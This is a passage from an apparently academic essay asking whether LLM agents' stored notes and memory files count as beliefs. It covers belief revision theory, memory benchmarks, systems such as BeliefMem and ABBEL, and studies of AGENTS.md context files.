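The order of the two pieces of text also affected the results, in opposite directions for the smallest model and the two largest. Order alone is rarely a good reason to believe one of two conflicting statements. If an agent's action depends on where the harness puts an entry, it is harder to say that the agent had a settled view. This was Perrier and Bennett's worry about the stability of agents.

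In another condition, the store held both the old value and the correct one, and the prompt contained no other current information. The two smaller models chose the old value half the time, while the two larger ones almost never did. The larger models did better than gpt-4.1-mini, which succeeded 30 times out of 55 in Mishra and Mishra's tasks, but choosing one of three rooms from a short prompt is much easier than finding the right value among retrieved text and using it in a series of actions. Hu and Ramachandran's models are also far smaller than those in most agents people use, so the exact numbers shouldn't be taken as typical.

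#### When the weights have no answer

Tests in which a passage contradicts what the model learned in training are a poor guide to how agents treat most private notes. The designer's agent, for example, learned nothing in training about the client's deadline that could conflict with the stored entry. An agent could have a low adoption rate for facts about famous people or programming libraries and a rate close to 1 for invoice deadlines.

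Hu and Ramachandran ran a test closer to this case. In one example, the model had to book a flight with the user's usual airline, and its only information about which airline that was came from a stored note. The note was out of date, but the prompt contained nothing current to compare it with. Reliance on the note was 0.92 for the smallest model and at least 0.99 for the others, compared with 0.33 for random choice.

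This experiment helps answer whether agents automatically endorse their entries, a question that the comparison with Otto's notebook left open. With no other information, these models nearly always used the note. But they had to pick one of three options, and even a reader who seriously doubted the note would pick the option it gave. The models could not check an old note with the client first, as an agent that doubted it might. A better test would let the model ask the user or look for confirmation, and count how often it did so before acting.

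When a memory entry conflicts with the model's weights, an experiment can test whether the entry overrides the answer the model would otherwise give, but private notes rarely conflict with the weights. If the weights contain no answer, it is easy to measure whether the agent uses a note, but this is weaker evidence of whether it takes the note to be true. The most informative conflicts for private notes are with other things the agent reads, such as a calendar or last month's invoice.

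### Following a text without believing it

An agent could act on its entries every time without believing them. Developers train models to follow instructions and use the material in the prompt, so an agent might treat "The client's invoices are due on the 15th" as something to comply with. Similarly, a hotel employee may tell guests that breakfast ends at ten because that is the time in the manual, while thinking the manual is wrong. An agent might also merely copy what it did before, as in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

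Researchers could test for obedience by presenting the same sentence as a confirmed fact, as somebody's guess, as a line from a story, or under the heading "Known errors". An agent that treats the sentence as a claim should act on it in the first case and rarely in the others. If it sends the reminder in all four, it is responding to the words regardless of whether anyone asserts them. Hu and Ramachandran's results on labels show that models are somewhat sensitive to this difference. They also found that models could wrongly follow outdated text that had no connection to memory, which suggests that part of what looks like trust in a store is a general tendency to follow text in the prompt.

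The instructions that come with a store also matter. *ConMem* tells the model to use a memory only when it is relevant and appropriate, while other harnesses might tell it to follow its notes. If an entry stopped having an effect when researchers removed such an instruction, obedience to the instruction would explain the effect better than belief in the entry.

Ruling out imitation requires a different control. The stored text should state a fact without showing an action to copy, and the later tasks should call for several different actions. If the designer's agent believes that invoices are due on the 15th, it should send a reminder on the 12th, say that an invoice sent on the 17th was late, and warn her that a holiday from the 10th to the 20th includes the due date. Copying would be a poor explanation for all three, because none of them repeats the entry.

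Researchers have used similar checks to study beliefs in the models themselves. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether models lie, which requires identifying what a model believes separately from what it says under pressure. It does this by checking whether the model's answers stay consistent across related questions, and larger models passed these checks more often. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studies false facts implanted in models. One of its tests asks a model about the causal implications of a fact, and a second model judges whether the answers fit the false version or the true one. Both methods would work for entries in a memory store. An agent would fail if it repeated the deadline when asked but saw nothing wrong with an invoice on the 17th.

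Consistency also has limits as evidence, because a model that is only playing a role can be consistent too. If a prompt asks a model to play a bookkeeper in a story where invoices are due on the 15th, it will probably warn the designer about the holiday as well. To test for pretence, researchers could give the agent a reason to stop pretending, by telling it that the story is over and that a real payment depends on its next answer. If it still goes by the 15th, a dispositionalist would have little reason to call it pretence, but a representationalist would still want to know what happened inside the model when it read the entry.

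## Experiments on whether stored entries are updated and combined

Beliefs normally change when new information contradicts them, and they combine with other beliefs to produce conclusions. But an agent that reliably acts on the entry "The client's invoices are due on the 15th" may keep doing so after the client has moved the deadline. It may also store both the deadline and the dates of the designer's holiday without ever detecting that they clash. People make both mistakes, but someone who always made them would hardly seem to have beliefs about the invoices.

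### A minimal standard for revision

Computer scientists and logicians call the study of how a rational agent should change its mind belief revision. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, distinguish three operations. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing, contraction removes beliefs, and revision adds a belief while removing whatever conflicts with it. Most work since 1985 builds on the AGM framework, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, which has eight postulates for rational revision. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) puts them into plain words, and two of them make a reasonable minimal standard:

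- Success. After the revision, the agent believes the new information.
- Consistency. However badly the new information fits the old beliefs, the result doesn't contradict itself, as long as the new information could be true.

An agent could meet both requirements by deleting its whole store and writing down only the new deadline. The AGM postulates exclude this because they also require the agent to change as little as possible. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) describes this principle as the core idea of the postulates.

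Logic alone often doesn't determine which old belief to give up. In an example that Almeida and Casals adapt, you believe that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. Then you learn that Massaguassú is in Brazil. You could resolve the contradiction by giving up any one of the three beliefs. Choosing between them in the AGM framework requires some ranking of beliefs, and Almeida and Casals note that the framework gives little guidance on where the ranking should come from.

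These are standards for an ideal reasoner, so an agent can sometimes fall short of them and still have beliefs, as people do. Success is debatable even as an ideal, because if the new deadline arrives in a suspicious email, the agent should check with the client before accepting it.

### Belief sets and belief bases

The original AGM theory is about belief sets, which contain everything that follows logically from their members. If a belief set contains the deadline of the 15th and the designer's holiday from the 10th to the 20th, it also contains the conclusion that an invoice falls due while she is away, along with infinitely many useless consequences, so nobody could write it down. A belief base is a finite list of sentences from which the rest follow. The base corresponds roughly to someone's explicit beliefs, and the belief set adds the implicit ones.

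A memory store is much more like a belief base, partly because it matters how the entries divide up the information. Suppose one agent has a single entry, "Invoices are due on the 15th and go to Priya in accounts", while another has the same information in two entries. The same conclusions follow from both stores. But if the due date changes and each agent deletes the entry with the old date, the first agent also loses the information that invoices go to Priya.

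Contradictions also cause fewer problems in a base. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent belief set contains every sentence, including "The invoices are due on the 3rd", while an inconsistent base just contains some sentences that conflict. A memory store is still not exactly like a base, because logic determines what follows from a base, whereas an agent's conclusions depend on which entries the harness retrieves and what the model does with them.

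### The invoice example

Suppose the client moves the deadline to the 20th, and the agent's store only adds entries. The store now contains both "The client's invoices are due on the 15th" and "The client's invoices are due on the 20th". Adding the new date was an expansion, but the change required a revision. The two entries conflict only if each invoice has a single due date. The store doesn't include that premise, so a program that checked the entries for formal contradictions wouldn't find one.

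The designer then asks when she has to send her invoice. An embedding search will probably return both entries, and the old one may even come first if the harness also ranks entries by how recently it used them. The agent normally sends its reminder three days before the deadline.

| Entries in the context window | What the agent probably does | Requirement that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the 20th | Reminds her on the 17th | Neither, on this occasion |
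| Only the 15th | Reminds her on the 12th | Success |
| Both, with the dates of writing | Uses the 20th, if the model compares the dates | Consistency in the store, though the model can make up for it |
| Both, without dates | Picks one or asks her | Consistency, and success if it picks the 15th |

The store contains the new sentence in all four cases, but in the second case the agent acts as if it had no record of the new deadline.

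The agent can make the two entries consistent without deleting either. It could reword the old one as "Until March, invoices were due on the 15th", which may still be useful.

Correcting the deadline doesn't remove conclusions that the agent already drew from it and saved, such as that the designer should finish the client's work by the 10th. A belief base has the same problem, because when a sentence is removed, the conclusions that depended on it disappear only if they weren't written down too. Truth maintenance systems, which AI researchers developed before the AGM framework, recorded the reasons for each belief so that the program could withdraw the belief when its reasons failed. The reflections in Park and colleagues' simulated town had pointers to their evidence, but the harness didn't use them to withdraw reflections when that evidence failed.

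### Tests of updating and inference

An early test of these abilities, *LongMemEval* (2024), has 500 questions about long histories of conversations between a user and a chat assistant. By the count in *SGMem* (2025), 78 of them are about information that changed, and 133 require connecting several sessions. Commercial assistants and long-context models of the time did much worse with these long histories than without them. Most of these models are now out of date, and the test is also limited as evidence about belief. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) point out in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* that an agent can answer most of the questions by finding the right passage, which doesn't require it to revise anything.

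Their own benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, includes a more direct test called FactConsolidation. The researchers paired true facts with rewritten versions that contradict them, then joined many pairs into one long text, with the rewritten version always later. The agent receives the text in pieces and has to memorise it. Each fact has a serial number, and the instructions tell the agent to use the one with the highest number when facts conflict. Some questions need one fact, such as which country a tool comes from, and others need several, such as where a certain person's spouse died.

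The table gives the percentage of correct answers on texts of about 262,000 tokens. The last four systems all used GPT-4o-mini to answer.

| System | One fact | Several facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, reading the text directly | 78 | 28 |
| GPT-4o, reading the text directly | 60 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the text directly | 45 | 5 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 48 | 3 |
| MemGPT | 28 | 3 |
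| Mem0 | 18 | 2 |
| Zep | 7 | 3 |

No system answered more than 28% of the questions that needed several facts. Zep did worst on single facts, although its designers built it to track changing information. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mem0 and Zep because, to save money, Hu and colleagues gave them the text in larger pieces than they gave the other systems.

The low scores in the second column seem to reflect difficulty in combining facts, as well as errors about individual facts. GPT-4o got 60% of the single facts right. If every harder question needed four facts, and errors about them were independent, it should have answered roughly 0.6⁴, or 13%, of those questions correctly, but it answered only 5% correctly.

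For systems that search a store, part of the reason is that a single search may not find every entry an inference needs. A search for "Where did Anna's spouse die?" may find the entry "Anna is married to Tom". The entry "Tom died in Lisbon" doesn't mention Anna, so a harness that searches only once, with the words of the question, is likely to miss it. The agent could then fail to infer that Anna's spouse died in Lisbon, even though its store holds both entries and its model is capable of the inference.

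Hu and colleagues also tested shorter texts. The reasoning model o4-mini correctly answered 80% of the questions that needed several facts when the text was 6,000 tokens long, but only 14% when it was 32,000 tokens long. So the model could do the reasoning when the relevant sentences were close together.

High scores on FactConsolidation would still be limited evidence of belief. The later facts are false, and the instructions tell the agent to prefer them. An agent that does well has followed a rule about serial numbers rather than weighed evidence. A low score may mean that the agent relied on the true version in its weights, a conflict that wouldn't arise for a private invoice deadline.

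#### Results from 2026

Zeng, Liu and colleagues reported much better results in *Use and Disuse*, published in October 2026. They tested seven systems on the questions that need several facts, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash throughout and texts of 6,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Their own system, Hippocam, averaged 71.7%. Letta, the successor to MemGPT, came second with 44.3%, and Mem0 scored 20.3%. ACE and ReasoningBank, which mainly store lessons about how to do tasks, scored zero.

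When Hippocam's agent finishes a piece of work, another model call replaces the messages about it with a summary. Later calls update facts and merge old summaries into more abstract ones. The original messages remain stored, and the agent can reopen them when a summary lacks a detail. Integration therefore happens partly in these background calls and partly in the model as it reads. At 64,000 tokens, preventing the agent from reopening messages lowered the score from 41% to 27%, so the summaries had lost some facts that the questions required.

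Hippocam's score fell from 97% at 6,000 tokens to 77% at 32,000 and 41% at 64,000. The 77% is far above the 14% that o4-mini scored at the same length a year earlier, and none of the other systems exceeded 37% at that length. But Zeng and colleagues tested their own system, and Hippocam's average of 71.7% isn't comparable with GPT-5-mini's 28%, which was measured on text four times as long as their longest. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can take in a million tokens at once, so a lack of room doesn't explain the decline with length.

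The agents also weren't told that later facts override earlier ones until they got the question. By then, a system that kept only one version might have discarded the wrong one. This favours systems that keep everything and let the model choose when it reads, so a good score doesn't show that the store itself is consistent.

Combining facts is difficult even when no stored entry has to be updated. Zeng and colleagues also used LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between invented people. Hippocam answered 81.5% of the questions about a single fact but only 40.8% of those that combined several, and every other system did worse on the second kind. The conversations average only about 9,000 tokens, so length can't be the whole explanation.

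#### Changes that nobody states

In all these tests of updating, the new fact openly replaces the old one. *STALE* (2026) instead tests "implicit conflict", where a later remark makes an old entry false without denying it. This is close to Weiskopf's objection that Otto's notes don't change when related facts change. The benchmark has 400 scenarios on more than 100 everyday topics, each with three kinds of question, and histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

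Suppose the designer's client writes, "From this month our parent company handles all supplier payments, and it closes its books on the 5th." The message doesn't mention the old deadline, the 15th. The first kind of question would directly test whether the agent thinks the 15th is still the deadline. The second would assume the old date, as in "Since the invoice is due on the 15th, can I send it on the 13th?", and the agent should object. The third would be a request to plan the designer's month, which would test whether the agent uses the new arrangement without a reminder.

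The third kind comes closest to what we expect of a belief. An agent might say when asked that the deadline has changed, but then put the old date in the plan. On a dispositional view, that would be an in-between case of believing. *STALE* also presents a prototype, CUPMem, that looks for affected entries and revises them when new information comes in, so that the model doesn't have to notice the problem later.

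### ABBEL: a summary in place of the history

Engineers who build memory systems increasingly use the word "belief." They mostly take it from the mathematics of acting on incomplete information, where a belief state is a probability for each possible state of the world, given everything the agent has observed. The systems they describe this way are designed to update and combine entries, which a plain list of notes doesn't do. Calling something a belief state doesn't settle whether the agent believes anything.

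Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, describe a system that throws away the agent's history and keeps only a short description of what the agent has learned. The harness calls the model twice at each step:

1. new belief state = model(instructions, old belief state, last action, its result)
2. next action = model(instructions, new belief state)

The prompt for the first call contains instructions to include all important new information and leave out plans. This keeps the text closer to a belief box than most notes files are, since those also contain intentions.

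Since the history is gone, anything the agent learned earlier can affect its next action only through the text of the belief state. This avoids a problem with notes files, where an old email in the context window can make an entry unnecessary. In Smith's terms, the belief state as a whole is about as essential as a stored text can be, though a particular sentence in it may still have no effect on what the agent does.

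Lidayan and colleagues tried the method with Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 on five tasks, including the word game Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind and a simulated customer service desk. The models generally did worse than when they could read the full history, by up to 17% for Gemini, 58% for R1 and 50% for V3. Much of the loss came from mistakes in the belief states that the models then copied from step to step. Some were reasoning errors, such as assuming that a code couldn't contain the same digit twice, and others were records of things that had never happened. The models corrected a mistake when an observation contradicted it, but by then they had often wasted too many turns.

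This is recognisably revision, and the model does it as it rewrites the text. Unlike copying a file, rewriting can introduce an error as well as fix one. Models also differ in how much they combine information. In the game Twenty Questions, R1 kept a compact summary, while Gemini's "belief state" was a log of every answer it had received.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write better belief states, using a game in which the player guesses a three-character code. Suppose the guess is 1-2-3, and the feedback is that the 1 is in the right place, the 2 isn't in the code, and the 3 is in the code but in the wrong place. The player can infer that the 3 comes second. Software can work out from the history which characters remain possible in each position, and the researchers rewarded the model only if its belief state exactly matched the software's answer. In this game,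 they could check whether the model had drawn the right conclusions from what it had seen, which nobody can do for a designer's notes.

With this training, the model made an average of 9.0 wrong guesses per game, compared with 10.8 when the only reward was for winning quickly and 9.7 for a model trained with the full history. In a more realistic programming task, Lidayan and colleagues used a general grading method that doesn't need the right answer. The model's code then passed 47.9% of the tests, up from 45.5% without grading but below the 51.9% of a model with the full history. None of their tasks lasted longer than 20 steps, so it is uncertain how well such a summary would survive months of rewriting.

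### Belief Memory: keeping rival conclusions

Rewriting a single summary commits the agent to one version of events. In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake whenever the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose an online service fails to respond several times, perhaps only because it was busy, and the agent stores "The service is broken". The agent then avoids the service, so it never finds out if the entry is wrong.

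Their system, BeliefMem, keeps several candidate conclusions about the same matter and gives each a score between 0 and 1. When a new observation supports a candidate, the harness raises its score by a rule called noisy-OR:

new score = 1 − (1 − old score) × (1 − strength of the new evidence)

A model estimates how strong the evidence is, and the score can't go above 0.99. If the observation supports a rival instead, the candidate's score drops to 0.25, and the system archives the earlier value.

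Suppose the designer's agent gives "the 15th" a score of 0.8 after the client's first email. A second email confirms the date with strength 0.7, so the score rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94. Then the client announces the move to the 20th. The new date is stored with a score of 0.8, and the old one's score falls to 0.25. The next time the designer asks about her invoice, the model receives both dates with their scores.

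The agent has accepted the new date but still treats the old one as possible. Being fairly sure of one date is consistent with giving another some chance. However, the values 0.8 and 0.25 break a rule of probability, because they add up to more than 1 and at most one of the dates can be right. Liao and colleagues accept this and call the values confidence scores.

A more serious weakness is that the score drops to 0.25 whether the old conclusion rested on one email or fifty. If somebody now forwards an old message that mentions the 15th, again with strength 0.7, the score for the 15th rises to 1 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.775, and the score for the 20th falls to 0.25. Liao and colleagues criticise ordinary memories because one misleading observation can flip them back to an error. Under these rules, one can also reverse BeliefMem's ranking, though the losing candidate stays visible. The system also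 treats any two different conclusions about the same matter as rivals, so evidence that the client likes green might lower the score for the client liking blue.

BeliefMem did somewhat better than its competitors in the experiments. On LoCoMo with GPT-4o, its answers scored 42.9 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 39.7 for Mem0. But Mem0 scored slightly higher on questions that require combining several facts, 42.6 to 41.2. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a Qwen3 model completed 58.7% of tasks with BeliefMem, 54.0% with the next best memory and 22.4% with no memory.

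It isn't clear how much of this comes from revising beliefs. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested Nous, another system that updates probabilities, on three LoCoMo conversations. Nous did no better than a simple rule of keeping the latest statement, because LoCoMo rarely contains contradictory evidence from unreliable sources. Updating helped a great deal on a test with contradictions and outdated facts, once Nous had an estimate of each observation's reliability based on signs of doubt in the wording. In ALFWorld, Liao and colleagues built the store from recordings of expert players before the test began, so the agents didn't have to revise it while they worked.

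When the researchers kept only the most likely conclusion on each matter, success in ALFWorld fell from 59.9% to 28.7% (they ran this comparison with half the recordings). When they kept all the conclusions but hid the scores from the model, it fell only to 51.8%. Seeing the alternatives apparently mattered more than seeing the scores. But the version with one conclusion did far worse than some ordinary memories that also store only one, so the drop probably exaggerates the benefit of keeping alternatives.

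Liao and colleagues tested revision more directly by planting 102 false conclusions and then feeding the system a mix of correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that kept one conclusion. They counted a conclusion as corrected if the true one ranked above it in the search results, so the test measured changes in the store rather than in an agent's behavior.

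BeliefMem splits integration into three steps. A model judges what an observation supports, the harness adjusts the scores by a fixed rule, and the acting model must weigh the candidates when it reads them.

### Beliefs tracked by a separate program

In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (September 2026), Kumar, Kumar and colleagues do all the updating in ordinary code. Their program tracks where objects might be in a simulated house. If a mug could be in any of five places, the program gives each a probability of 0.2. If the agent opens one of them and finds no mug, the program sets that place to zero and raises the other four to 0.25. If the agent finds the mug, the program gives its location a probability of 1. The agent can query the program for an object's location and get a list of possible places, most likely first.

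This program automatically meets both requirements of the minimal standard because it always accepts what the agent has just seen and its probabilities always add up to 1. After ruling out four places, it also concludes that the mug is in the fifth, which no single observation shows.

The researchers compared it with a memory-only version, which recorded everything the agent had seen. If the agent asked about an object it hadn't found yet, this version returned only a statement that the object hadn't been observed. Two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, consistently did better with the probabilities than with memory alone, in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments.

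The program also had information from the game's rules about where each kind of object could be, which the version with only memory lacked. Some of the program's advantage therefore came from extra facts about the game, so the comparison isn't purely between memory and belief. In one task, Sonnet 4.6 with only memory used up all its moves looking for an egg, partly in places where eggs never appear in the game. With the program, it looked in fewer places and found the egg in the garbage can.

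Kumar and colleagues addressed part of this problem by changing ALFWorld so that objects were much more likely to be in some places than in others. They gave one group of agents the possible places with their probabilities, and another group only the places. Both groups completed about the same share of tasks, but the agents that saw the probabilities finished sooner, so the probabilities did help them decide where to look first.

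Sonnet 4.6 already completed most ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tasks without help, and the program made it only slightly faster there. The program helped much more in BabyAI, a grid world where the player sees only a small area at a time. A strong model may be able to keep track of a simple house from its history alone, and need outside help only when the situation is harder to follow.

Kumar and colleagues wrote the program by hand for each game and don't offer it as a practical solution. Nobody could list in advance everything a client might change about her invoices. The design also makes it less clear whether the language model or the whole system has the belief. The model does none of the updating and has to query the program to find out where the mug might be. If the belief belongs to the whole system, the system revises it very well, but if it belongs to the model, the model is only consulting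 a reliable source.

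## What the notes of deployed agents show

Most of the experiments used memory stores that researchers had filled for the test. The stores of deployed agents grow over weeks or months as the agents and their users write down whatever seems useful. Observing these stores can reveal problems that arise on real tasks and take longer to appear than a test lasts. But there is no matching run without the notes for comparison, and the logs of which entries reached the context window are often private.

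### What the agent gets without looking

Coding agents read their own notes and the instruction files that people write for a project, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for Codex and many other agents. Chat assistants also keep notes. The table is based on late-2026 documentation from Anthropic (the Claude Code docs and *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*) and OpenAI (the guide to Codex memories, *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* and *Memory in ChatGPT*).

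| Store | Supplied automatically | Looked up or loaded later | Who writes or edits it | How the developer describes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLAUDE.md | Files in the working folder and the folders above it | Files in subfolders, once the agent works there | People, or Claude on request | Context, with no guarantee that Claude complies |
| Claude Code's own notes | The start of the index | Files on particular topics | Claude and the user | Context |
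| AGENTS.md in Codex | Files from the project's top folder down to the working folder, up to 32 KiB by default | Anything beyond the limit | People | The place for guidance a team requires |
| Codex memories | A short summary | Longer notes | Codex, in the background | A "helpful local recall layer" |
| Claude's chat memory | Topics saved from earlier chats | The earlier chats themselves | Claude and the user | Everyday context about the user |
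| ChatGPT's memory | Details that ChatGPT selects as relevant | Past chats, when they seem likely to help | ChatGPT and the user | Personalisation, as distinct from direct guidance |

Unlike a hook, none of these texts binds the agent. OpenAI recommends AGENTS.md for rules that must always apply, but the file still reaches the model as text. If a project has several such files, Codex joins them, and OpenAI says those closer to the working folder override the others because they come later in the prompt. Claude Code also puts more specific files later, but Anthropic says that if a user's rule conflicts with a project's, Claude may follow either. In both products the earlier instruction is still in the context window, so which one the agent follows depends on the model.

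Claude Code's notes are better candidates for belief than the instruction files for two reasons. First, Claude saves deadlines and decisions that it can't work out from the code, and leaves out facts that it can, such as where files are. The notes are therefore more likely to be essential in Smith's sense. Second, the harness records when Claude last wrote each note, and Claude sees that date when it rereads the note.

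However, Claude Code keeps its notes until Claude or the user removes them. It eventually deletes its transcripts of old sessions, so a note can outlast the conversation that would show why Claude wrote it. Saved memories in ChatGPT and in Claude's chat app also remain after the user deletes the chat they came from.

### Two chat assistants that changed in opposite directions

Claude's chat memory used to be a single summary of the user's conversations, which the system updated every 24 hours. For most users, Claude now saves separate topics during the chat. Anthropic says that if a designer mentions that a deadline has moved, her next conversation will include the change. ChatGPT's memory began as a list of individual items and is now a broader summary that ChatGPT continually updates.

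The separate topics are closer to McCarthy's list of premises. A user can read, correct, or delete each one. Smith's readability clause is harder to check for ChatGPT's newer memory, because a user can't see all of it. OpenAI says that the summary page may leave out details, and that the sources listed under a response may not include everything that shaped it. Asking ChatGPT what it remembers only produces more text from the model.

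ChatGPT users can also select "Don't mention this again" for a remembered fact. This makes the assistant less likely to bring the fact up but doesn't delete its source. An observer who saw only the conversations couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had lost the fact or was leaving it out.

Privacy rules also affect what a store contains. By default, Claude doesn't save topics such as the user's health or religion, and it never saves immigration status, even if the user asks. An agent may therefore take a user's illness into account throughout one conversation and have no record of it in the next, whereas a doctor who left the illness out of her notes for privacy would still remember it.

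### Facts, instructions, plans and records

Anthropic gives two examples of things a user might ask Claude Code to remember. One is to always use pnpm instead of npm (both install code packages), and the other is that certain tests need a local Redis database. Claude saves both to the same store, but only the second can be true or false. The first is an instruction, so it can't be believed. An agent that follows it might also believe that the user prefers pnpm, but that is a separate claim, which the store may not contain.

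Most of the entries in these stores are of four kinds:

| Kind of entry | Example | Candidate for belief? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report of fact | The tests need a local copy of Redis | Yes |
| Instruction | Always use pnpm | No, although the agent may infer what the user wants |
| Plan | Draft the March invoice next | No, it is closer to an intention |
| Record of an event | The client said on Monday that she would pay by Friday | Yes, but only about what happened |

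The last example could count as a belief that the client said she would pay, but not as a belief that she will pay. Long records of an agent's own actions are even weaker candidates for beliefs, because agents tend to imitate them.

The developers' categories don't separate facts from plans and instructions, so a program that used them to find an agent's beliefs would also collect many notes that aren't beliefs. Claude Code labels its notes as about the user, feedback, the project or outside references. The project label covers both deadlines, which are facts, and ongoing work, which may include plans. Anthropic's examples of well-written instructions for CLAUDE.md include a factual statement about which folder contains certain code.

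A single entry can also combine an instruction with the reason for it, and only the reason is a candidate for belief. The blog guide *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) recommends storing the reason for an important decision along with the decision. If an instruction to report errors in a certain format is stored with the explanation that other companies' programs read the error code, the reader can judge whether the instruction still makes sense when the requirements change.

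### Instruction files on real code

More than 60,000 public code repositories contain a file such as AGENTS.md. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help coding agents. They used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file, and 300 from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of tasks from popular projects that don't have one. Each task was based on a real change to the project, and the agent succeeded if its code passed a set of tests.

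The study tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with two GPT-5 models, and Qwen Code with a smaller Qwen3 model. Each agent attempted the tasks without a context file and with an agent-generated one. Each also attempted the 138 new tasks with the context file written by the project's developers.

Compared with having no file, the generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. The developers' files also made the agents take more steps and cost more, with the average cost of a task for Claude Code rising from $1.15 to $1.30.

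The agents hadn't ignored the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that gap is probably because the projects whose files mention uv are the ones that use it. But on the same tasks, agents with a file ran more tests, read more files and used more of the project's own tools than agents without one, which is better evidence that the text changed what they did.

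Most of these files include an overview of the code, which didn't help. Agents with an overview needed about as many steps to reach the relevant files as agents without one, and GPT-5.1 mini needed more. That model sometimes searched for the context file and read it again, even though its text was already in the context window. An overview can be true and easy to read without being essential, since a competent agent can find the relevant files by searching the code.

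All the tasks were in Python, which is well represented in the models' training data, and each agent attempted each task only once in each condition. The models are also no longer current. Khatri (2026), an independent researcher, tested somewhat newer models in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, running Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17 tasks from three Python projects. Khatri compared agents with no context file, with the whole file in the prompt, and with a set of files they could look up. Both agents ran most tasks three times in each condition, for 288 scored runs in all.

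Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without a file, 56% with the file in the prompt and 56% with files to look up. Codex passed 59%, 57% and 53% in the same three conditions. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the study was small. It would have detected even a difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time, according to Khatri's simulation.

Khatri also found that the runs that nearly succeeded had failed mostly because of programming mistakes. One task called for software that renews a login before it expires, but the agent wrote software that tries again after the login has failed. Giving the agents the project's real AGENTS.md never turned a near miss into a success. The overall result is therefore weak evidence against belief, since an engineer can know everything in a project's documentation and still write a bug.

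A smaller but more relevant result comes from opshin, a compiler project whose AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt and worked for an average of 2,689 seconds. With the file in the prompt, the averages were 2.44 runs and 2,066 seconds. When Claude Code had to look the file up, they were 1.67 runs and 2,032 seconds.

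The warning is a report of fact and contains no instructions. To act on it, an agent has to combine it with something else, such as the aim of finishing soon, which is how beliefs normally guide action. If the file also contained instructions about which tests to run, some of the effect could come from agents obeying them.

The evidence is thin, though. Khatri noticed the pattern only after the main analysis, and the comparison of test runs covers four tasks. Codex took about as long with the file as without it. Khatri calls the effect dose-dependent because the number of full runs falls from each condition to the next. But for opshin, the file in the prompt and the file to look up had the same content, so one can't be a larger dose than the other. The difference between those two conditions may well be due to chance.

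### Notes that nobody opens

Tim Kellogg, a programmer, describes a longer-running agent in *Strix the Stateful Agent*. This is a single case, reported by the person who built the agent and uses it every day. Strix helps him keep track of his commitments. It acts when he sends a message, every two hours, and whenever it has scheduled itself to act. The harness rebuilds the context window for each message, and the system prompt includes a warning that anything Strix hasn't written down will be gone by the next one.

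Strix has short blocks of memory and a journal, and the harness puts the blocks and the latest 40 journal entries into every prompt. It also has files, which it sees only if it opens them. When Kellogg wrote about Strix, its lists of current tasks and commitments were still in files. He reports that this made its responses somewhat inconsistent, and he was moving the lists into the blocks. The commitments were in the store throughout, but Strix's behavior depended on whether it had opened the right file.

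The journal separates some of the kinds of entry in the table above. It has one field for what the user has said he will do and another for what Strix itself intends. Kellogg also says that he can tell Strix "remind me later" and it will pick a sensible time, because it knows his working hours and his children's bedtimes. If so, Strix in everyday use combines several stored facts to reach a conclusion he never stated, which is what the benchmarks tried to measure. But he doesn't say how often it picks a bad time, or which entries were in the context window when it picked a good one. He keeps the files under version control, so their history would at least show when an entry changed.

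An agent can also miss a note because the note is in another agent's store. In an example from UT Austin lecture slides, Claude saves a project rule in its memory on one laptop, and an agent working on the same project on another machine never sees it. In another example, a user and an agent spend 40 minutes tracing a bug to the way one command prints folder names on Windows. The next session starts with an empty context window, and the agent uses the command again. The slides recommend putting project facts in shared files.

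### Notes that time makes false

A stored sentence can become false even if the agent receives no new information. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a user who once mentioned being in Singapore. Later, at home in California, the user asks for takeaway food that is still open, and ChatGPT lists places in Singapore, where it is 5:19 in the morning. The example is the developer's illustration of a known fault and does not come from a log.

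Unlike in the example where the client changed the deadline, nobody told ChatGPT anything that conflicted with its note. It only had to take into account that trips end. A month after a friend left for a week in Singapore, a person would no longer believe the friend was there, even without hearing any news.

ChatGPT's newer memory makes such updates in the background. OpenAI says it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's score for accuracy over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. OpenAI reported these scores from its own test, and about a quarter of the answers were still wrong in 2026.

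### What a summary leaves out

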